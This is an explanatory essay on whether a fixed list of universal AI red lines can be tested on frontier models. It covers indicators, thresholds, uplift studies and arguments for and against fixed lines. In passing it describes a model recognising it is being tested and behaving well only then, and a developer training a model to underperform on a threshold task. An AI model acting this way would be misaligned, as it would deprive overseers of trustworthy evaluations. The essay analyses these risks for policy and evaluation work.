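# Can a fixed list of universal AI red lines be tested on frontier models?

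## What a red-line indicator is and how a model is tested for one

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, what it may be able to do, or what people may use it for. Crossing it is considered unacceptable and calls for a stop or some other strong response. Scientists, campaigners and some governments want one agreed list of red lines for all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Applying such a list requires indicators, which are measurable signs that a model is near or over a line, such as a test score or an observed act. An indicator's threshold is the value at which the line counts as crossed, and a yellow line is an early-warning threshold below the red one. It is not yet known whether testers can apply one list in the same way across different models, companies and countries and get meaningful results.

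### Where the lists come from

One of the lists came out of Beijing in March 2024, from the second session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those who attended, and the newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories. The text they signed, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five lines:

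- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans have expressly approved this and help with it.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
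- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it. They also said developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai accepted the voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Instead of adopting a shared list of what is forbidden, each company promises to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether its models have reached them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below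 the threshold. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which the model will run, but an assessor should be able to tell whether a model has breached them.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed. The campaign calls on governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states in late November 2026 to begin discussing a framework for AI risk. The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any of them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers, defended this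 in an online discussion, writing that exact wording is finicky and has to come out of a dedicated negotiation.

The organisers report that the same six domains came up independently at six workshops in five countries: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. The workshops may not have been fully independent, since a single campaign convened all six. One of them, the Athens Roundtable, brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts their discussion into seven domains. It folds children's safety into manipulation and adds two: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The Future Society also notes that the individual red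 lines in its report had notable support but not full consensus.

Other lists cover different areas. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) names four areas of concern. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), written by members of one of its councils, offers nine example lines, including defamation and discrimination. The lists share a narrower core: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, and systems that escape human control. The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, gives the same three priority for evaluation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

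### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The Global Call's organisers divide their example red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. But they describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and several of the examples concern only ability. For testing, the examples fall into three groups.

| Kind of limit | Examples from the Global Call | Where evidence of a breach would come from |
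|---|---|---|
| Uses: what people do with a system | Giving AI authority over nuclear launch; deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control; mass surveillance and social scoring | Inspection of institutions, their orders and their equipment |
| Behaviours: what a system does | Passing as human without disclosure; producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors; helping someone to develop weapons of mass destruction | Trials of the system as its users meet it; incident records |
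| Capabilities: what a system can do | Replicating or significantly improving itself without authorisation; disrupting critical infrastructure by cyberattack; persuading people better than human experts can; escaping immediate shutdown | Trials that push the system to its best performance |

Some entries depend on more than a model's capabilities. The persuasion line combines a capability, outdoing human experts, with a use, manipulating large populations. Whether operators can shut a system down depends on the model, the machines it runs on and who controls those machines. The organisers classify impersonation and child abuse material as uses.

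The difference between the last two rows matters for testing. A capability is what a model can do when pushed to do its best, while a propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. A model that could copy itself to another server, but never does, breaks a red line on capability but not one on behaviour. The Beijing statement has both kinds of line. Its replication line is about what a system is "able to" do, and its power-seeking line is about actions. A tester measures capability by trying to draw out the model's best performance, and propensity by setting up a situation and watching what the model does. The propensity test can be undermined by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is in a test, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass.

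Limits on use, by contrast, cannot be checked by testing the model, because they govern what people do with it. Two governments could run identical copies of one model, the first to summarise weather reports and the second inside its nuclear launch system. Every test would give the same result for both copies, but only the second government would breach the red line on nuclear launch authority. The same problem applies to mass surveillance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a system may be capable of surveillance while the rule forbids deploying it for that purpose. Training a model to refuse such requests makes abuse harder, but a ministry can switch to another model, so the refusal is no evidence of whether the ministry conducts mass surveillance.

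Inspectors and courts therefore have to judge whether a limit on use has been followed, and the World Economic Forum's contributors expect enforcement to come mostly as penalties after the fact. Participants at the Athens Roundtable doubted that anyone could verify whether a human overseer of a weapon judges each decision or just approves whatever the machine proposes. A model test can check only parts of such limits. For instance, the same participants wanted a ban on weapons that cannot tell combatants from civilians, and a tester can measure that ability. (Governments have yet to agree on binding rules for these weapons. At UN talks in November 2026, they agreed to two more years of talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.) No single set of model tests, however good, can cover a list that includes both uses and capabilities.

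### From a feared harm to a decision

Help with a biological weapon is the worked example here because every list above that names its red lines includes some version of it. Going from that concern to a verdict on a particular model takes seven steps, and each step involves at least one choice that the wording of the red line doesn't settle.

The *harm* comes first. Here it is a deadly outbreak of a pathogen that someone made or altered with a model's help. Defining it already requires choosing how many deaths count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Californian law SB 53, which treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Someone mainly worried about a pandemic would presumably set the number of deaths far higher.

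The next part is a *threat model*, an account of who would do the harm and with what skills and equipment. The Beijing statement covers "actors" of any kind. The IPU is concerned about weapons development by non-experts. The main risk that The Future Society reports also involves novices, though its introduction to the subject includes states. The choice of threat model can reverse a test's result. An AI model that guides a beginner through routine laboratory work may add nothing for a trained virologist, while one that proposes new protein structures may help the virologist but not the beginner.

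Once there is a threat model, someone has to name the *required ability*, which is what the AI model must be able to do for the person in the threat model to succeed where they would otherwise fail. Participants in London said the missing link was expertise, in the form of understandable instructions for acquiring and combining materials, which once took years of training and access to a high-end laboratory. If they are right, the test should check whether the model can give clear instructions. If the obstacle is instead manual skill or the supply of materials, a model with flawless textbook knowledge changes little. Jackson and colleagues make this point when they call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and a target that is vulnerable to it.

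The *test task* stands in for that ability, since testing it directly would mean building the weapon. An evaluation gives a model tasks or situations and scores what it does. The simplest version here is a set of questions about laboratory methods. A more demanding one has the model write out a procedure for experts to grade. An uplift study comes closest to the threat model. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model's help than with other resources such as the internet, and researchers measure it by recruiting people and giving the model to only some of them. The Future Society's version adds a third condition in which the AI works alone; participants suggested it for testing manipulation, but it also applies here. Jackson and colleagues consider question sets and other benchmarks useful mainly for showing that an ability exists, and weak evidence of how likely or damaging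 its use would be.

After choosing the task, testers decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing power to bring out a model's full ability. They also choose a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. And they decide whether to leave on the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get. Testing with safeguards off measures the model's capability, while testing with them on measures how the product behaves towards someone who wants a weapon. If the safeguards are on, testers must also decide how hard to try to get round them.

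The task yields a *score*, which can be calculated in more than one valid way. In an invented example, 100 people attempt a harmless stand-in task with only the internet, and another 100 attempt it with the internet and a model. Ten people finish in the first group and twenty in the second. An evaluator could report that the model doubled the success rate or that it raised the rate by ten percentage points. Both figures are uncertain because chance affects how many people finish. With groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about zero to about twenty percentage points.

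A *threshold* determines whether a score counts as crossing the red line. The same invented result meets a threshold of "twice the baseline" but misses one of "fifteen points more". The existing texts give little guidance on where to set the threshold. The Beijing line uses the word "substantially", and Jackson and colleagues complain that "meaningful uplift", another common phrase, identifies the right worry but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. They describe one method for deriving a number, proposed by Murray and colleagues in 2025. Analysts split a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the size of the damage. They estimate all three without AI, then have experts judge how far a given benchmark score would shift each one, which gives a range for expected yearly harm. The detailed models that Jackson and colleagues describe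 are of cyberattacks. For biology, choosing a threshold seems to depend much more on judgement.

The last step is the *decision* to stop training, hold back the release, release with stronger safeguards, or carry on. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer makes this decision itself and may go ahead if it assesses that the remaining risk stays below its threshold. Whoever decides has to weigh a false alarm, which keeps a harmless and useful model off the market, against failing to detect a dangerous one.

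Two competent teams could follow this chain in good faith from the same sentence in the same list and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Three things that "fixed" can mean

People who argue over whether red lines should be fixed often mean different parts of that chain. Fixed *domains* means that the list of subjects, such as biological weapons, doesn't change. Fixed *thresholds* means that the level of danger that counts as crossing a line, such as doubling a novice's chance of success, doesn't change either. Fixed *tests* means that every model faces the same tasks under the same conditions, year after year.

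The domain, the threshold and the question set can easily be changed separately. For example, a regulator could replace the question set every six months while keeping the domain and threshold fixed, or a company could use the same questions for years and change only the threshold.

It is fairly clear from the founding texts that their signatories wanted less than the word "fixed" suggests. The Beijing signatories left the list of domains open to additions and wanted testing to keep pace with the technology. The Seoul companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. Participants in London expected to keep refining the lines throughout 2026. The World Economic Forum's contributors come closest to asking for permanence. They require a good red line to apply consistently "across contexts, geographies and times", but that requirement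 applies to the prohibition and leaves the choice of test open. Almost nobody in this group asks for a fixed test. The real disagreement is about fixed thresholds, which may turn out to be in the wrong place but constrain developers more than thresholds they can move.

### What a test has to do

For a result to mean something, a test has to meet four requirements.

A red-line test must be reliable, meaning that repeated tests, or different testers, give the same result. Reliability depends on how testers interpret the line as well as how they run the test. If one laboratory takes "help with a biological weapon" to include general lessons in virology and another does not, they will mark identical transcripts differently. The World Economic Forum's contributors concede that this line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the recipient's intent and background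 knowledge.

The score must also reflect how dangerous the model is. A test is valid to the degree that it measures what people take it to measure, and a reliable test can still have low validity. A multiple-choice quiz on microbiology can give the same score every time, in every laboratory, and still be a poor guide to whether anyone could make a weapon with the model's help.

Test results must be comparable across models and over time, or a universal list will in practice apply differently to each model. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General called for comparable assessments and common terminology in November 2026. Comparison requires a common scale and a stable baseline. For autonomous work, one candidate scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model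 completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For uplift, the baseline is what attackers achieve without AI, and it is becoming less stable. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become steadily harder to measure because AI is being built into ordinary tools. Two uplift studies done some years apart might then get different results because the comparison group changed, even if the models did not differ.

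A result must also be able to change a decision. Someone with the authority to stop a release has to receive the result before the release, and must have decided in advance what a bad result will lead to. The Beijing signatories wanted working methods in place before there was any meaningful risk of a model crossing a red line. An uplift study needs recruits, a comparison group and time for people to attempt the task, so it has to start well before the launch date, quite possibly on an earlier version of the model than the public will get.

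## The case for one fixed list

The organisers of the Global Call want governments to hold every advanced AI developer to shared, enforced thresholds. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, helped organise the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Some signatories work for companies the list would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The text they signed is only a few paragraphs long, so most of the detailed argument comes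 from the organisers.

### Companies that set their own limits

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds. The organisers' launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, objects that nothing stops Meta, xAI or anyone else from setting them too high, or from setting none. Even a company with a sensible limit can reinterpret it when its next model comes close to it. If the limit is "meaningful uplift" and a test shows some uplift, the company can decide that the amount isn't meaningful.

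The argument assumes that a company loses money or market position by stopping, that a vague limit can be read in more than one way, and that the company chooses the reading. The organisers add that a careful company cannot solve the problem alone, because it would fall behind its less careful rivals. A shared definition with a number in it would leave less room for reinterpretation and bind the rivals too.

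CeSIA's recruitment notice *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006. We're hiring* compares the AI industry to banking before the 2008 crash. Banks used their own statistical models to calibrate their capital requirements, the share of their own money they had to keep against losses. Supervisors could read the books but couldn't compel changes, and rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they graded. The comparison plausibly explains how self-set limits fail, though it isn't evidence that an AI company has bent one. It also suggests that a common threshold may not be enough, because the banks had a requirement to meet but controlled the measurement. AI companies would be in a similar position if they shared a threshold but each still chose its own questions, elicitation and harness.

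### Drawing the line early

The organisers don't expect a sudden jump between current models and superintelligence, or a big warning shot along the way. If capabilities rise a little with each release, every new model looks acceptable next to the one before it. Developers could then pass the point after which people can't regain control without anyone noticing. The line therefore has to come before that point. This reasoning depends on progress being gradual, some of the harm being irreversible, and there being no visible sign when the point is passed. If a first disaster were small enough to recover from and clear enough to learn from, governments could wait for it before setting a line.

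Forecasts give little help with the timing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, in which experts thought AI systems might be able to spread across the internet on their own as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. People may also disagree about whether a red line has already been crossed. One commenter under the launch post pointed to a paper whose title says frontier systems have already passed the self-replication red line, but the commenter took the paper to show only that replication is possible in principle, and thought current systems still couldn't do it at full scale on the internet.

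If progress is gradual, though, any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The Future Society reports that participants at the London session raised this problem about self-improvement, because companies already use AI to improve AI and any limit the participants picked would be contentious. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also had to pick a number for the tolerable chance of a catastrophe. The organisers accept that any number is somewhat arbitrary and wouldn't mind if someone added or removed a zero, so long as there was a limit. *AI risk thresholds*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which signed the call, similarly argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting for certainty.

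Civil aviation regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one per billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from component tests and a long record of flights. There is no such record for pandemics started with a model's help. A regulator could write a threshold of "one in 10,000 per year" into an AI rule, but so far there is no good indicator of whether a model meets it.

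Drawing the line too early also has drawbacks. OpenAI was nervous about publishing GPT-2 in 2019, and the organisers themselves now think a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. They worry that false alarms would make later warnings less credible.

### What rivals can accept

When Segerie announced the campaign, he said that if nations can't yet agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The Global Call describes red lines as the lowest common denominator among states. On this view, governments can disagree about free speech, economic policy and the military balance and still share an interest in avoiding an engineered pandemic. This holds only if the disaster would cross borders, each government expects to lose more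 from it than it would gain from the dangerous capability, and each can tell whether the others are complying.

There is some support for one fixed list. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Signatories of the Global Call include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The IDAIS Beijing statement also proposed bringing in reluctant countries by making their access to global markets depend on whether their domestic rules meet the global standard.

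The organisers also cite arms-control treaties from during and after the Cold War, but these offer uneven support. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification measures. A reader of the launch post objected to its use as a precedent, quoting an account in which the Soviet Union massively expanded its secret weapons programme right after signing. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had asked for verification because of it. If verification is needed, a short list of shared disasters is only a start, and much of the argument depends on whether one country can check another's models.

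The assumption that each government would rather avoid the disaster than have the capability is also doubtful for some red lines. London participants noted that offensive chemical and biological capabilities have strategic value, which gives states a reason not to restrain themselves.

Seeking agreement also made the text less precise. The organisers decided against putting the word "extinction" at its centre because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They chose the loss of "meaningful human control" instead, which they found policymakers considered more concrete. That may well have been good diplomacy, but it leaves testers to decide what counts as meaningful.

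### A rule that outsiders can check

When a company announces that the remaining risk from its model is acceptable, outsiders mostly have to take its word, because the judgement draws on unpublished tests and on how the company weighs harm against benefit. If the rule is a published score on a specified test, another laboratory can run the test and see whether the model passes. Such a rule will misjudge some models, but its supporters can accept those errors because a company can't quietly reinterpret the limit.

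A commissioner at the Global Council for Responsible AI, which runs a separate red-lines initiative, similarly argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* that a promise of human oversight doesn't demonstrate that anyone can actually interrupt the system. Participants at the London session reached a strong consensus for mandatory third-party evaluations before release. They also discussed licensing private verifiers, similar to product-safety certifiers such as UL Solutions, and having developers make cryptographic commitments. In a typical scheme, the developer publishes a short code before release, calculated from its records. If it later alters the records, the code no longer matches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a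 possible international oversight body.

All this works only if outsiders have access to the model and the test can settle the question. On the second condition, the campaign's essay on the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, puts the burden of proof on developers but acknowledges that "probably they cannot" prove that current language models will stay behind a given line.

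A test can prove that a model breaks a "never" rule far more easily than it can prove that the model doesn't. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to get help with a weapon and the model refuses every time. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Even this is too optimistic, because it treats real requests as random draws from the same pool as the test, while attackers, according to the essay, deliberately search for prompts that work.

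According to the essay, regulators should set the requirement anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, and developers who can't meet it should redesign their systems. Taken literally, this would keep many of today's models off the market. A rule based on a score avoids this problem because the tester only has to report whether the model reached a number, but the rule's usefulness then depends on what the score measures.

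### Harmonising what companies already do

The organisers think this work can build on existing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's commits the company to halt further development at a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to the Global Call, the remaining task is to harmonise and strengthen the definitions. This plan assumes that the companies test for overlapping dangers, that their definitions are close enough to merge, and that they would accept the merged version.

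AI companies' frameworks overlap, but their definitions have less in common. As a sign of urgency, the Global Call reports that in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological misuse risk of its newest models "medium" and OpenAI rated that of its own "high". But the companies used separate frameworks, so a reader can't tell whether the models differed or only the scales.

One of two projects CeSIA proposed in November 2025 was to combine the companies' published frameworks into a single minimum definition of unacceptable risk. Campaigners could then tell governments that every major laboratory already supports at least this much. CeSIA suggested starting with automated AI research, where OpenAI and Anthropic had similar thresholds but measured them differently. OpenAI partly used how quickly a new generation of models arrives, while Anthropic used growth in effective training compute. Segerie (2026)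 lists a workshop in London in March 2026 where representatives of Anthropic, DeepMind and other laboratories compared risk thresholds and discussed harmonising them.

A minimum merged from companies' existing thresholds would settle on the laxest one. Suppose company A would stop at a test score of 60 and company B at 80. Both already agree that a model scoring 85 is over the line, but only A agrees about a model scoring 70, so the only threshold both already support is 80. A merged minimum would stop companies from going above 80, and it would bind companies that have no threshold at all, but it would not address the complaint that the existing thresholds are too high. CeSIA wants to deal with that separately, by first setting an acceptable level of risk and then using risk models to work out which capabilities would exceed it. The companies would then no longer be agreeing to something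 they already accept.

The other project is a public website with indicators of how close AI systems are to dangerous thresholds, based on the laboratories' own evaluations. It would give policymakers early warning. Whoever builds it has to put results from different companies on the same scale and update them as new models come out.

The nearest official step so far is the Paris Call of November 2026. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a common public repository, ABC Color reports. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also commits them to a common evaluation framework, with methods that keep pace with new capabilities. But the declaration contains no shared risk limits, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). There would therefore be no agreed limits to compare the repository's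 results against. Ten AI companies and six countries signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Without Google, the repository may lack results from one of the three companies whose frameworks the organisers most want to merge.

### Premises about measurement

Some of the premises behind these arguments are about incentives and politics, such as whether a company would bend its own limit or a government would give up a useful weapon. Experiments on models can't settle those. Five others are claims about measurement, and researchers can check them:

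- Drafters can word a line clearly enough that two testers reach the same verdict.
- Test scores track the danger that the line names.
- Results from different companies and testers compare with one another.
- An indicator keeps its meaning until the dangerous model arrives, even if that is years after the line was drawn.
- Governments can share tests and results, including with rivals, without giving away the secrets that make a test useful or a weapon possible.

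## The case against fixed lines

Some researchers who take the dangers seriously still doubt that fixed red lines would help. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems taking over the work of building better AI. Twenty of them called this one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to address it, and even supporters saw problems. A line precise enough to test may no longer match the danger, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem. Verifying that developers are obeying the line may be impossible. And whoever draws it could easily do so too early or too late.

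Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for published work on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so it can't show what share of AI researchers oppose red lines. The first author alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants into the positions shown in the charts. The team didn't measure whether a second human coder would have agreed.

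The questions also covered only automated AI research, which is an unusually hard case for a red line because companies profit from it and are moving into it gradually. By contrast, no company sells a model as a bioweapons assistant. Someone who rejects a limit on automated AI research might well accept one on weapons.

### Precise lines and the dangers they stand for

A forecasting researcher in the study described the specification problem as a trade-off: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. The argument has four premises:

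- Nobody can safely test for the feared outcome itself, such as AI research moving too fast for people to supervise.
- Testers therefore need something they can observe, such as a score on a set of tasks.
- The score leaves out some of what makes a model dangerous and includes some things that don't matter.
- The more exactly drafters define the line, the more it depends on the score and the less on the danger.

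Suppose a treaty bans any model that scores above 80% on a fixed set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It would ban a model that scores 85% because it writes excellent code, even if that model couldn't run a research programme because it can't tell a promising experiment from a pointless one. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The treaty would also allow a model that scores 75% but has good research judgement, although its developer can pay engineers to fix its code. A developer whose model was heading for 81% could train it to do slightly worse on those tasks, and even a score that hasn't been manipulated may mean less as models change.

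The last premise is the weakest. Vague wording doesn't bring a line closer to the danger, because someone still has to choose a measure later, possibly the company whose model is being tested. A line can also be both exact and close to the danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's line for a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates an earlier version of this line as quite precise but objects that Anthropic didn't indicate how it would measure the acceleration. Drafters apparently must choose between lines that are close to the danger and lines that are easy to test, but they can write either kind precisely.

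Most companies have based their lines on capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they no longer relate to a concrete accident or harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to restore the connection for misuse by starting from expected harm and working back to a capability. This produces a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though the numbers have important uncertainties. For biology, the method lacks a key input, which is expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

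A crude score may be good enough for deciding which models to audit, but it is much harder to defend as the only ground for a ban. Supporters of red lines can answer that a smoke alarm is also only a proxy, since it detects particles in the air, goes off when someone burns toast, and can miss a slow fire. People install smoke alarms anyway because a false alarm is a brief annoyance and smoke doesn't learn to avoid the detector. A mistaken ban is far more serious, and a model can learn to avoid detection. An audit is a milder consequence than a ban. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses thresholds that would trigger an audit, notes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and can be more predictable for companies.

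### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic tried something close to fixed lines. Its 2023 policy set capability levels in advance and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the matching safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned some of the policy's requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

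Anthropic (2026) called the pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

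Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning global action (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). If he is right, moving the line doesn't help, because any line will be too early to persuade governments or too late to protect people.

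Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which the old policy constrained, and ambiguity wasn't the only reason for the change. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's main justification was that it would fall behind if it slowed down while its competitors didn't. The old threshold also did some good. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, so it activated stricter safeguards without proof that the risk was high. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. An ambiguous result was enough to justify safeguards that the company could feasibly adopt, but it would have been much weaker grounds for a pause that might last years.

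### Checking that developers comply

The consequences of crossing a line also affect whether a company admits it. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. Campaigners want outsiders to judge whether a line has been crossed for much the same reason.

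Several interviewees doubted that outsiders could verify compliance with a red line on self-improvement. One researcher at a frontier company thought verification would be "a nightmare". Of the 20 participants with a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less information about them. Self-improvement is also hard to define, since a routine change that makes an AI system's code run faster could arguably count. Some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

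That last worry applies mainly to bans on an activity, such as letting an AI system improve itself, which a developer can do in secret. Checking a model against a published test before release is less intrusive, because the inspector needs access only to that model, not to everything the company does. But a pre-release check doesn't help with a model the company never intends to release.

### Too early or too late

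One interviewee warned that red lines set early could hinder beneficial development, while those set late would be useless when people needed them. Another, at a frontier company, expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach the threshold without much happening, and the ban would then have blocked progress for nothing.

The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in full in February 2019, citing its progress in generating text and the potential for misuse. OpenAI released larger versions in stages from that May and the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms hadn't appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. The Global Call's organisers concede that banning GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake, but still think caution was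 reasonable on the evidence available then.

OpenAI could reverse its decision within nine months because it didn't need anyone else's consent, but governments would need far longer to change a treaty. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons have reached a 14th year without binding rules, while activists say that drones able to strike targets independently are already in use. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said. At that pace, a red line may come too late to prevent the harm, and correcting a badly placed one may take years.

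GPT-2 is only one false alarm, though, and later warnings have had better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos produced 181 working exploits in a test using Firefox vulnerabilities, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, mocked the company for releasing Mythos with guardrails two months later. But Anthropic had said from the start that it would develop safeguards before making such models broadly available, so the release doesn't show that the warning was false. A red line on what users can get out of the product could have allowed that release, but one on capability alone would have blocked it however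 good the guardrails were.

### Dangers missing from the list

Another objection is that no list of forbidden cases can be complete. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that a ban on instructions for making illegal drugs, for example, has to cover every dangerous output, phrasing and context, and that the possible combinations are unlimited. People discover new dangerous outputs, and add rules against them, only after a model has produced them.

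This objection works well against lists of forbidden outputs, but most proposed red lines are broader. A ban on helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction covers any number of prompts, just as a law against murder doesn't need to list the weapons. The objection still applies to testing, because testers can try only a sample of those prompts.

A list of broad dangers can also leave something out. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it added the risk of a model sabotaging the training of its successors. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been actively assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to see cyber risks as unlikely to be catastrophic. Six weeks later it withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. This gap supports the sceptics, but it is weak evidence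 for flexible lists because a revision created it.

Lee proposes measuring how a model ranks values, types of evidence and sources of information, and demonstrated this with about 397,000 forced choices by seven models. One of Lee's 27 warning signs is that a model picks security over other values at least 95% of the time, and one model did so 96.6% of the time. Lee calibrated the thresholds on the same seven models, so a model counts as abnormal partly because it differs from the other six. Lee also acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the link between these rankings and what a model does when it answers freely. The 27 warning signs are also a list, so they may be incomplete too.

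### Reporting instead of limits

Many sceptics of fixed lines would rather make companies disclose what they are doing. Almost all of the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, often unprompted, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. The most common proposals included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research and more visibility into the models they use internally. A participant from a nonprofit wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as the technology develops. With disclosure rules, governments wouldn't have to agree in advance on where the danger begins, and they would lose much less if they guessed wrong.

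Parts of this already exist. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's new policy commits it to publishing reports every three to six months that assess the overall risk from its models and explain its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards, but as recommendations for the industry.

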